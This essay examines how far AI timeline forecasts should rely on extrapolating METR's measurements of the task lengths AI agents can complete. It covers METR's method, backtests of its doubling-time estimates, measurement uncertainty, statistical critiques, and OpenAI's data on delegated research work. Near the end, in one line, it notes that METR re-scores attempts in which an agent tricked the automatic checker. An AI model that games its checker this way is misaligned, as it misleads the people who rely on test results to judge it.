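# How much weight AI timeline forecasts should give to the growth in AI agents' task horizons

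## What is a horizon extrapolation, and what does giving it weight mean?

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to replace the programmers at a leading AI company or do most office work. Forecasters draw on evidence such as the computing power used in training, expert opinion, the revenue of AI companies, and how much AI tools speed up programmers. In March 2025, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, added a data series on the length of tasks that AI agents can finish, measured by the time a skilled person needs for the same tasks. An agent here is a language model running in a loop with tools such as a command line, so that it can take many steps without a person prompting each one.

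Horizon extrapolation means extending the growth in AI agents' time horizons forward to estimate when agents will manage some longer task, such as a month's or a year's work, and then treating that date as the arrival of a milestone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, had a time horizon of two seconds. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. Whether the method deserves much trust depends first on what a time horizon measures.

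### How METR obtains a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, most in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to write code for graphics processors that makes a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. All the tasks are verifiable, meaning that a computer can check the result quickly without human judgment.

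METR then timed skilled people doing the tasks, in more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no such times. Agents attempted each task about eight times, and an attempt counted as a success if it met a threshold set to match human performance.

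For each agent, the researchers fitted a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The other two quantities, β and h, come from the fit. β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

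With natural logarithms, the same equation makes the odds of success equal to (h/t) raised to the power β. Suppose an agent has h = 2 hours and β = 1. Its odds are 4 to 1 on a 30-minute task, a success rate of 80%. They are even on a two-hour task and 1 to 4, or 20%, on an eight-hour task. So this agent's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons and nearly the same doubling time (204 days against 207).

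Horizon estimates are least reliable at the long end, where few task lengths have been measured by timing people. When METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks in January, 31 of them were eight hours or longer, but only five of those had been timed this way. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR had warned that estimates above 16 hours from that set were unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from newer and harder tasks.

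The slope of the trend is more robust than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and an error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Stronger people may have done the harder tasks, however, and this untestable bias could change the doubling time too.

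### What the number does not measure

Readers often misinterpret the chart, according to an MIT Technology Review article that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises. The hours in a horizon describe the difficulty of the task, but the most common mistake is probably to read them as the time the agent spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent with a two-hour horizon typically finishes the tasks it completes several times faster than a person would.

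A 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent could do 27 hours of an employee's work unsupervised. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with full instructions, and the people it timed were new to the project, as a new hire or freelancer would be. In a small experiment by Kwa and colleagues on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times and were lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, which nobody has shown, 27 hours of work for an outsider would take an insider about 1.5 to 5.5 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that the gap is even wider in everyday work.

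A model can also have a 50% horizon of a given length without having a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task.

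### From the chart to a date

To get a date from the chart, a forecaster has to assume a growth rate, choose a task length, and assume that agents that can complete tasks of that length have reached the milestone. If today's horizon is h, the chosen length is L, and the horizon doubles every D months, it will reach L in D × log₂(L/h) months.

Suppose the task horizon is 27 hours in November 2026. A work month is 167 hours, about 6.2 times as long, so the horizon would have to double 2.6 times to reach it. That would take 9.5 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or 18 months at seven months per doubling, the long-run rate in METR's original paper.

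| Task length (50% success) | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 months (January 2027) | 4 months (March 2027) |
| Work month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| Three work years (6,000 hours) | 7.8 | 28 months (spring 2029) | 55 months (mid-2031) |

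Moving the target from a month to a year adds 13 months at the fast rate and 25 at the slow one. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds roughly seven to nine months at the fast rate, or 14 to 18 at the slow one, because the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter. An error in today's horizon shifts every date by the same amount. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 shifts the date by about four months at the fast rate, whether the target is a week or three years. The effect of an error in the doubling time grows with every doubling still to go, so for distant milestones it soon exceeds the effect of any error in the starting point.

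Estimates of the growth rate vary with the starting year. In METR's January 2026 data, the doubling time was 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar acceleration in several measures and linked it to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It also cautioned that the acceleration may be limited to work that a computer can check, because such work suits reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success.

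Part of the recent rapid growth in horizons may also come from measuring tasks by human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons without METR's assumption that multiplying human time by a given factor always makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In the new estimates, difficulty for AI barely rises with human time between 2 and 30 minutes, while elsewhere the relation is close to the one METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so a growth rate fitted to those years may overstate their progress. This would be a reason to prefer a rate fitted to the newest models, but there are too few of them.

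The line may not stay straight either. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, says that shortages of chips, energy or investment could slow the growth, while AI that helps with AI research could speed it up. The group also argues that the horizon should eventually become infinite, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. Even a small bend in the line can change a forecast considerably. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, a horizon of one work year would be about 17 months away instead of 22, and the horizon would become infinite after 36 months.

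### Matching a length to a milestone

Everything so far yields a date for a task length. To get a date for something that matters to the world, forecasters need to say which length goes with it, and this is the shakiest part of the chain. Much of the current debate uses milestones that the AI Futures Project defined:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
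- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Of the three milestones, AC is the closest to METR's tasks, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. SAR also requires what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions and of selecting and interpreting experiments, and a horizon on well-specified coding tasks measures little of that. TED-AI is even further from METR's tasks because it covers law, medicine, management and everything else that experts do. A horizon extrapolation is therefore fairly direct evidence about AC, but it is evidence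 about SAR and TED-AI only when combined with other assumptions.

The required length could also be much shorter than it looks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that a one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to divide among several people, while a month-long project can be divided quite well and a year-long one almost always is. So perhaps few tasks are truly a year long. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size, with some agents assigning the pieces and others doing them. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting up a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task. But if it worked even for most software, the relevant length would fall between the table's week and month rows, and the year row would hardly matter.

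Forecasters often plot horizons against effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the computation, a training run that uses it counts as three times as large. Using effective compute lets a forecaster ask what happens if spending on chips slows down, which a trend over calendar time cannot show.

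Another common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. METR does not measure every model's horizon, so some analysts estimate the missing horizons from ECI scores, which adds uncertainty.

### What it means to give the extrapolation weight

Forecasters who say that they "put a lot of weight" on the trend can mean rather different things.

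Most literally, weight is a share in a mixture. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated how much effective compute AC requires in three ways, based on time horizons, on how much AI speeds up programmers, and on revenue. Each author assigned weights to the three methods, and the model combined them into an overall forecast. For example, using invented numbers, if the horizon method gives a 60% chance of AC before 2029, the other two each give 30%, and horizons get a third of the weight, the result is 40%. But a method's weight alone doesn't determine how much it changes the forecast. The three methods gave quite similar dates for AC, so the authors could have changed their weights considerably without moving the forecast much.

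Weight can also mean how much a new reading changes a forecast. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, after the reading of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she guessed more than 100 hours. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, and she relied as much on the model having solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and on agents having built very large programs from precise specifications. A big revision does not guarantee a better forecast. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her January guess, although it was measured on different and harder tasks.

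A new horizon measurement can also move a forecast in the opposite direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and he judged that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much.

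The third meaning applies when the trend is one input to a larger model. In the original AI Futures Model, horizons set the effective compute that AC requires, and assumptions about chips, researchers and automation then determine when AI companies will have that much. We can measure the weight of horizons in such a model by changing the horizon input, holding everything else fixed and seeing how far the date moves, but we can't express it as a percentage. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives an example. Daniel Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary for AC from three years to one. On a plain exponential with his four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. His median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, but he had also adopted a faster doubling time and METR's newer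 data, so the cut accounts for only part of the shift.

Even then, the forecaster's own view may differ from the model's output. In December 2025, the model gave a median of late 2030 with Eli Lifland's settings. He moved it to mid-2032 by judgement, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. The size of that correction reflects how much weight he gave the model. A forecast can also change a lot for reasons that have little to do with the horizon trend. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts for SAR forward to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and the largest reason was METR's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic.

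## How well has the trend predicted later models?

METR published its trend in March 2025, so there are now 20 months of newer models to check it against. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about one hour. METR had fitted a doubling time of seven months to models released since 2019, and at that rate the best horizon in November 2026 would be about 7 hours. Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours. Horizons kept growing, as the trend implied, but the longest was nearly four times what the seven-month doubling time predicted.

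A faster version of the same trend predicted later models much better. The original paper noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, and a forecaster who trusted only the most recent models could have used a doubling time of about four months. That rate implies a horizon of 32 hours. The actual growth from one hour to 27 took 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The paper's headline doubling time was seven months, which is now easy to forget. Newsroom America's summary of the November update even gives four months as the finding of the original plot.

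In March 2025, METR gave a range of one to four doublings a year. Over 20 months, that implies a task horizon of anywhere from 3 to 100 hours. The outcome fell inside this range, but the range is so wide that almost any growth would have.

The same exercise works from later starting points. In August 2025, when GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, ryan_greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically and 135 days for that year so far. In January 2026, fits to METR's data beginning in 2019, 2023 and 2024 gave three different rates.

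| Date of forecast | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Implied for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1 hour | 7 months (models since 2019) | 7 hours |
| March 2025 | 1 hour | 4 months (recent models) | 32 hours |
| August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 210 days (historical) | 11 hours |
| August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 135 days (2025 models) | 25 hours |
| January 2026 | about 5 hours | 196 days (since 2019) | 18 hours |
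| January 2026 | about 5 hours | 131 days (since 2023) | 34 hours |
| January 2026 | about 5 hours | 89 days (since 2024) | 83 hours |

Rates fitted to the whole period since 2019 were too low every time. Using only the newest models worked in March and August 2025, but in January 2026 it implied a task horizon of 83 hours, three times what METR went on to measure, and the fit starting in 2023 came closest. Without hindsight, it is hard to state a rule that would have picked the best years to fit on all three dates.

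### Three task suites, not one

The one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different tests. METR used its original suite, Time Horizon 1.0, for models released up to November 2025, and switched to the larger Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. For the November 2026 update, it added tasks that take people far longer and more open-ended ones that call for judgement. The 27-hour figure covers only the tasks with checkable answers.

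The figures for o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5 in the table below come from tdo (2025), who posted them in *tdko's Shortform* when METR's GPT-5 report came out. The first readings from February 2026 come from akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*.

| Date of reading | Model | 50% horizon | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | about 1 hour | 1.0 |
| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 1 h 32 min | 1.0 |
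| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 1 h 50 min | 1.0 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2 h 17 min | 1.0 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 4 h 49 min | 1.0 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 6.6 hours | 1.1 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 14.5 hours, later corrected to about 12 | 1.1 |
| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 hours | November 2026 suite |

A single trend line through horizons measured on different task suites can mislead, because changing the suite can alter the slope even when the models stay the same. A version of GPT-4 from November 2023 had a horizon of nine minutes on suite 1.0 and four minutes on suite 1.1. The nine-minute figure gives a doubling time of 4.8 months between that model and Opus 4.5, two years later. Using the four-minute figure and leaving Opus 4.5's horizon unchanged shortens the doubling time to 3.9 months.

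METR acknowledges that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the suite. It never re-measured the models from before 2023 on suite 1.1, so its trend since 2019 on that suite still uses their results from suite 1.0.

The results from suite 1.1 and the November tasks are harder to reconcile. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is only 1.2 doublings in nine and a half months, or one every eight months, but METR estimates the current doubling time at 3.6 months. At that rate, 27 hours in November would imply about 4.4 hours in early February, below METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6. The mismatch shrinks if the best model came out some time before METR reported on it. Otherwise, either suite 1.1 overestimated Opus 4.6's horizon or the new tasks are harder for AI than the time they take humans would suggest, and both explanations seem plausible.

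If the new tasks are harder hour for hour, the best models' horizon on the old kind of task is longer than 27 hours, and the backtest's forecast of 83 hours was closer than it looks. Testing on the old suite can't settle this, because today's models can do nearly all of its tasks.

The change of suites does not alter the conclusion that the seven-month rate was too slow. For that rate to have been right, the November suite would have to overstate horizons by a factor of 3.7 compared with suite 1.0. The evidence so far suggests that it understates them.

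### Forecasts with dates on them

Backtests like these are a bit too easy because the person doing them already knows the answer. Forecasts published in advance are better evidence, but there are few of them.

The clearest example is Cotra's January forecast, which had a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026. She started from Opus 4.5's horizon of roughly five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and she noted that this pace would give somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She went a little higher because recent growth might have been faster, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. When she revised her forecast in March, she wrote that these numbers already felt much too conservative, and that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks in December.

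At METR's current rate of growth, the time horizon would rise from 27 hours in November to about 35 by the end of December, which is above the median she forecast in January but within her range. To pass 100 hours by then, as she guessed in March, it would have to double nearly twice in six weeks.

That comparison isn't quite fair. The March guess was about software tasks like those in the old suite, and she doubted at the time that METR could build enough new ones to test it, so nobody can score it properly. Still, on the only measurement available, the forecast she based mainly on the long-run trend, with a little acceleration, did better than the one she made after an exciting new data point.

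Some forecasts of much faster growth failed sooner. When GPT-5's 80% horizon was measured at 25 minutes, a commenter replying to tdo pointed out that the faster-than-exponential curve from *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter did not expect any model to reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year, and none did. In February 2026, METR first estimated Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about one hour.

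Predictions of a slowdown have not come true so far either. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after the January 2026 update, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of AI companies' spending on computation, because a large budget can't grow tenfold as quickly as a small one. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, which matches METR's November estimate. The slowdown had therefore not appeared by November, although the essay's prediction runs to the end of 2027.

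### How firm are the measurements?

All these comparisons ignore the uncertainty in the horizon estimates, which is large. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. The interval for Opus 4.5, from 1.8 to 20.4 hours, was nearly as wide in proportion. The two intervals overlap so much that the measurements alone barely establish that Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5.

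Such wide intervals are to be expected when a test has become too easy. To estimate a 50% horizon well, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent usually completes and plenty that it usually fails. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most tasks in the original suite took people eight hours or less, and even the expanded suite was nearly saturated by February. With so few failures left, the outcomes of a handful of long tasks determine the result. METR posted its warning about readings above 16 hours on 8 May, the day it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

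Small choices in the analysis also start to matter near saturation. METR (2026) found that it had made a mistake with regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Fixing it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with Opus 4.6 falling from 14.5 hours to about 12 as a result. Older models' horizons fell by less, so the mistake had also made the trend look steeper than it was.

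The choice of company makes a bigger difference than that. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day in February as Opus 4.6, and akimakimov gives its first measured time horizon as 6.5 hours, slightly below that of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The two new models' measured horizons therefore differed by more than a factor of two. METR's trend follows the models with the longest measured horizons, which is reasonable if the question is what the best AI can do. But when measurements are this noisy, the record-holder tends to be a model whose horizon was overestimated, so a forecast that starts from the latest record probably starts somewhat too high.

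An agent's 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as its 50% horizon, so it isn't an independent measurement. METR (2026) explains that the curve has only two parameters and so can't fit the easy and the hard tasks separately. As a result, an agent that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. The agent in the earlier example had a β of 1, a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If it starts to solve some very long tasks and does no worse on anything else, the fitted curve gets flatter. If the 50% horizon rises to three hours and β drops to 0.7, the 80% horizon falls to 25 minutes. The finding that 50% and 80% horizons double at similar rates is therefore weaker support for the trend than it seems.

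The checks on the growth rate are more reassuring. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human timings widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. The doubling time barely changed, even when a timing error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3. This is because if every task takes people twice as long as METR thought, every model's horizon doubles, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same.

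However, that protection applies only within a suite, and the backtest from March 2025 compares results from two suites. If the November suite had an error of that size and suite 1.0 had none, the true reading would be between 12 and 62 hours, and the average doubling time since March 2025 would be between 3.4 and 5.6 months. Even 5.6 months is shorter than seven months, but the range is too wide to tell whether growth has been speeding up, holding steady or slowing down since 2025.

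### Is an hour the same size everywhere on the chart?

In their October 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, the statisticians Drew Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory, the statistics behind many school and university tests. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is at the same time, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Their simpler model is

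log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time and α is the ability of the particular AI. The function f converts human time into difficulty. METR's method amounts to assuming that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it be a spline, a smooth curve made by joining several simpler ones, and required only that it never slope downwards. Their second model also lets individual tasks, and families of related tasks, be easier or harder than their length suggests.

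To compare the methods, they hid about a fifth of the 79 task families at a time, fitted the models to the rest, and scored the predictions on the hidden tasks. Both new models beat a slightly improved version of METR's method on all 12 scores. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of those horizons moved outside METR's original confidence intervals because f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

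The flat stretch can't have produced the growth since March 2025, because all of that growth has been above one hour, where f is close to straight. But the four-month rate that predicted this growth so well came from models that were still crossing the flat stretch, so the rate may have been right partly by luck.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that in 83% of cases, an AI either succeeded every time it tried a given task or failed every time. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. Running an agent more times on the same tasks therefore does little to narrow the intervals. METR needs more tasks, and long ones are expensive to write and to time.

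Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability score α of each AI, rescaled to fit the same axis. The points were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than the horizons from their own better-fitting model. METR may in effect have been plotting general ability on its task suite and labelling it in hours. The trend would still be real, and Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth. But extending the trend means turning future ability scores into hours, which requires knowing f for tasks longer than about 30 hours, where nobody has measured it. Horizons could jump from a week to several months with little real progress if f has another flat stretch, or stall while AI keeps improving if it has a steep one.

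In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units. Saying that progress is exponential, or that it has doubled in speed, requires a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree represents the same change in temperature. Test scores don't provide such a scale. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be silly to call them 50% better.

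The objection gives odd results when applied to time horizons. If capability were proportional to hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about 5 hours to 12, would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic axis, the same step is just over one doubling. On the ECI, AI has improved in close to a straight line. Lewis argues that the horizon and ECI charts are essentially the same chart with the vertical axis stretched differently, and that the data can't be used to determine which stretching is right.

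Lewis's argument also weakens one piece of apparent support for the faster growth rates, Epoch AI's finding that several measures accelerated at once. The measures may not be independent evidence, because people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day from one another and use similar judgement each time. A change in the tests could therefore make several measures accelerate together even if the models' progress had not sped up.

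I think this problem damages a horizon extrapolation less than it first appears to when the forecast is about the tasks themselves. "By December 2026, agents will succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours" is true or false however anyone draws the axis. Lewis accepts that the problem mostly goes away when the thing measured is the thing one cares about, as with a sprinter's time over 100 metres. Stretching the axis also preserves the order of the points on it, so one can test a forecast that agents will pass some threshold by a certain date without equal units. And the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that data can reveal at least some distortions, because if AIs do about as well on half-hour tasks as on two-minute ones, relabelling the axis can't make those tasks differ in difficulty.

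The objection is stronger against the steps before and after that claim. The forecaster first has to assume that the logarithm of the horizon in hours will keep rising in a straight line over time, and the only reason to expect this is that it has roughly done so until now. The later step converts hours into a milestone such as AC, but the chart gives no basis for saying that an AI with twice the horizon is twice as close to replacing a company's engineers.

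### Why the record is thin

Task horizons doubled nearly 11 times before March 2025, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about an hour. But METR measured the early models in retrospect and chose the curve after seeing the data, so only later models test the trend as a forecasting method, and they cover fewer than five doublings.

The backtest's seven forecasts are also not seven separate tests, because they all end at the same November reading. If that number is too high or too low, every verdict changes. The models in between are hardly independent, since each company builds on its last model and they all took up reinforcement learning on checkable tasks at about the same time. The backtest therefore covers one trend during one period in how AI companies train models. Nobody has yet been able to observe how the trend behaves when that training method stops producing gains or a better one replaces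 it.

A change in the trend would also take longer to notice than most people assume. Suppose the doubling time had lengthened from 3.6 months to five. After a year, horizons would be about half of what the old rate implied, which is still within the factor of 2.3 by which a measurement could be off. The gap would take more than 15 months to exceed that factor. No METR suite has remained adequate for measuring frontier models that long. Suite 1.0 was used for ten months, and suite 1.1 for a little over three before METR posted its warning about long horizons.

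*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth curves to all of the suite 1.1 data and finds that they explain the past about equally well but disagree strongly about the future. In its original paper, METR ruled out a straight line and a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date, because an exponential fitted much better. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which levels off, because it has seen no sign of levelling off. That is a fair reason for not fitting one, but the early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, so the absence of levelling off so far is no evidence that the growth will continue.

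The record also has gaps, since METR has limited staff and doesn't measure every notable model. After its May 2026 update, its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as having no published horizon. Each measurement also depends on decisions by METR's staff, who choose the software that connects a model to its tools, limit how much text it can produce, and re-score attempts in which an agent tricked the automatic checker.

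The record supports some forecasts much better than others. A work month is 2.6 doublings beyond 27 hours, fewer than the trend has already covered since March 2025. The record is short, but it does support a forecast that AI agents will handle well-specified software tasks of that length by late 2027, give or take most of a year. A work year is 6.2 doublings beyond 27 hours, which is further than anyone has successfully extrapolated this trend. How much the record helps in forecasting AC depends on the task length that AC requires, and the backtest helps very little in forecasting SAR and TED-AI.

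## Do agents manage tasks of the same length in real research work?

Researchers often give agents work without the full instructions or automatic checks that METR's tasks have. Since September 2026, OpenAI has published figures on how agents do with such work inside the company. Based on these figures, agents seem to have a 50% horizon of roughly two hours when nobody steps in to help, compared with 27 hours for the best public models on METR's tasks. How much this gap should delay a forecast depends on its cause and whether it is growing.

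### How often agents finish what researchers give them

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers the company's research organisation from January to July. An AI agent classified each delegated task by whether it had succeeded and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and plotted success rates only where it had at least 50 sessions from at least 50 people.

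Success rates generally rose over the period, but agents needed more steering as tasks got harder. A person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the last six months. These hours are estimates of how long the tasks would take a person. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) gives them as the time the agents took, a mistake many readers also make with METR's chart.

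OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), used a revised method and reported how often agents succeeded without human intervention. The table shows the main results, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human time | Unassisted success, March 2026 | Unassisted success, October 2026 |
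|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of task mattered as much as its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unassisted 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) counts the remaining 75% as failures, which is too harsh because some of those tasks may have succeeded after a person stepped in.

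The same distinction explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If a researcher corrects an agent twice during a three-day task, the agent may still save most of that time, but the task doesn't count as an unassisted success.

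We can use METR's logistic curve to convert these success rates into rough horizons. If we place each band at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours, the two success rates for a month determine the curve's two parameters.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the curve (β) | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

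Two points always fit a two-parameter curve exactly, so this fit can't test whether the curve has the right shape. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they lie far below the shortest tasks in the data. Still, the 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. This 50% horizon is almost the same as the one METR measured for GPT-5 in August 2025, so by this measure OpenAI's delegated work is about 14 months behind the benchmark.

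From March to October, the 50% horizon in this rough fit doubled about every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months but faster than the old seven-month trend. The 80% horizon barely moved, because agents improved proportionally more on the longer tasks and the curve became flatter. Someone who followed only the 80% horizon would have seen almost no progress over those seven months, even though unassisted success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled.

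### Whose hours?

Part of the gap may arise because METR and OpenAI measure human time differently. METR counts the hours a newcomer to the project would take. OpenAI describes its hours only as the time a human would take, and the classifier's estimates may well be for a researcher who knows the company's code. If newcomers to that code would take 5 to 18 times as long as people who know it, as they did on METR's own code, that could account for the whole twelvefold gap.

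Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that several things made METR's human timings too long. METR paid people by the hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task got the bonus for speed. METR's researchers watched 50 recordings and found that people spent 25–75% of their time on short tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to forward a network port.

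If the timings were too long by the same factor for every task, the growth rate would not change. Witkin replies that the error is probably larger for long tasks, since an expert can shorten a long job far more than a short one, and that correcting it would make growth slower. But removing the time spent on instructions would make growth faster, because it would cut a ten-minute task to between 2.5 and 7.5 minutes and hardly change an eight-hour one. Nobody has measured how the two effects balance, so Witkin's conclusion that the graph "cannot be saved" is too strong. The argument does establish that METR's hours are a poor guide to how much of an experienced employee's time an agent can replace.

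The other possible explanation is that real work is messier. Kwa and colleagues note that, compared with real tasks, few of theirs penalize a single mistake or require careful use of a scarce resource, none involves other agents, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. They also scored the tasks on 16 such factors. Witkin points out that no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. The newest of those models dates from early 2025, so this is little evidence of how well today's models perform, but it does suggest that messiness lowered success rates.

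If the gap comes mostly from whose working time is used to measure a task's length, it should stay roughly constant, and agents' performance on real work should improve about as fast as METR's horizon. If the main cause is that real work is messier, progress on real work could be slower for years, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer.

### Researchers change what they delegate

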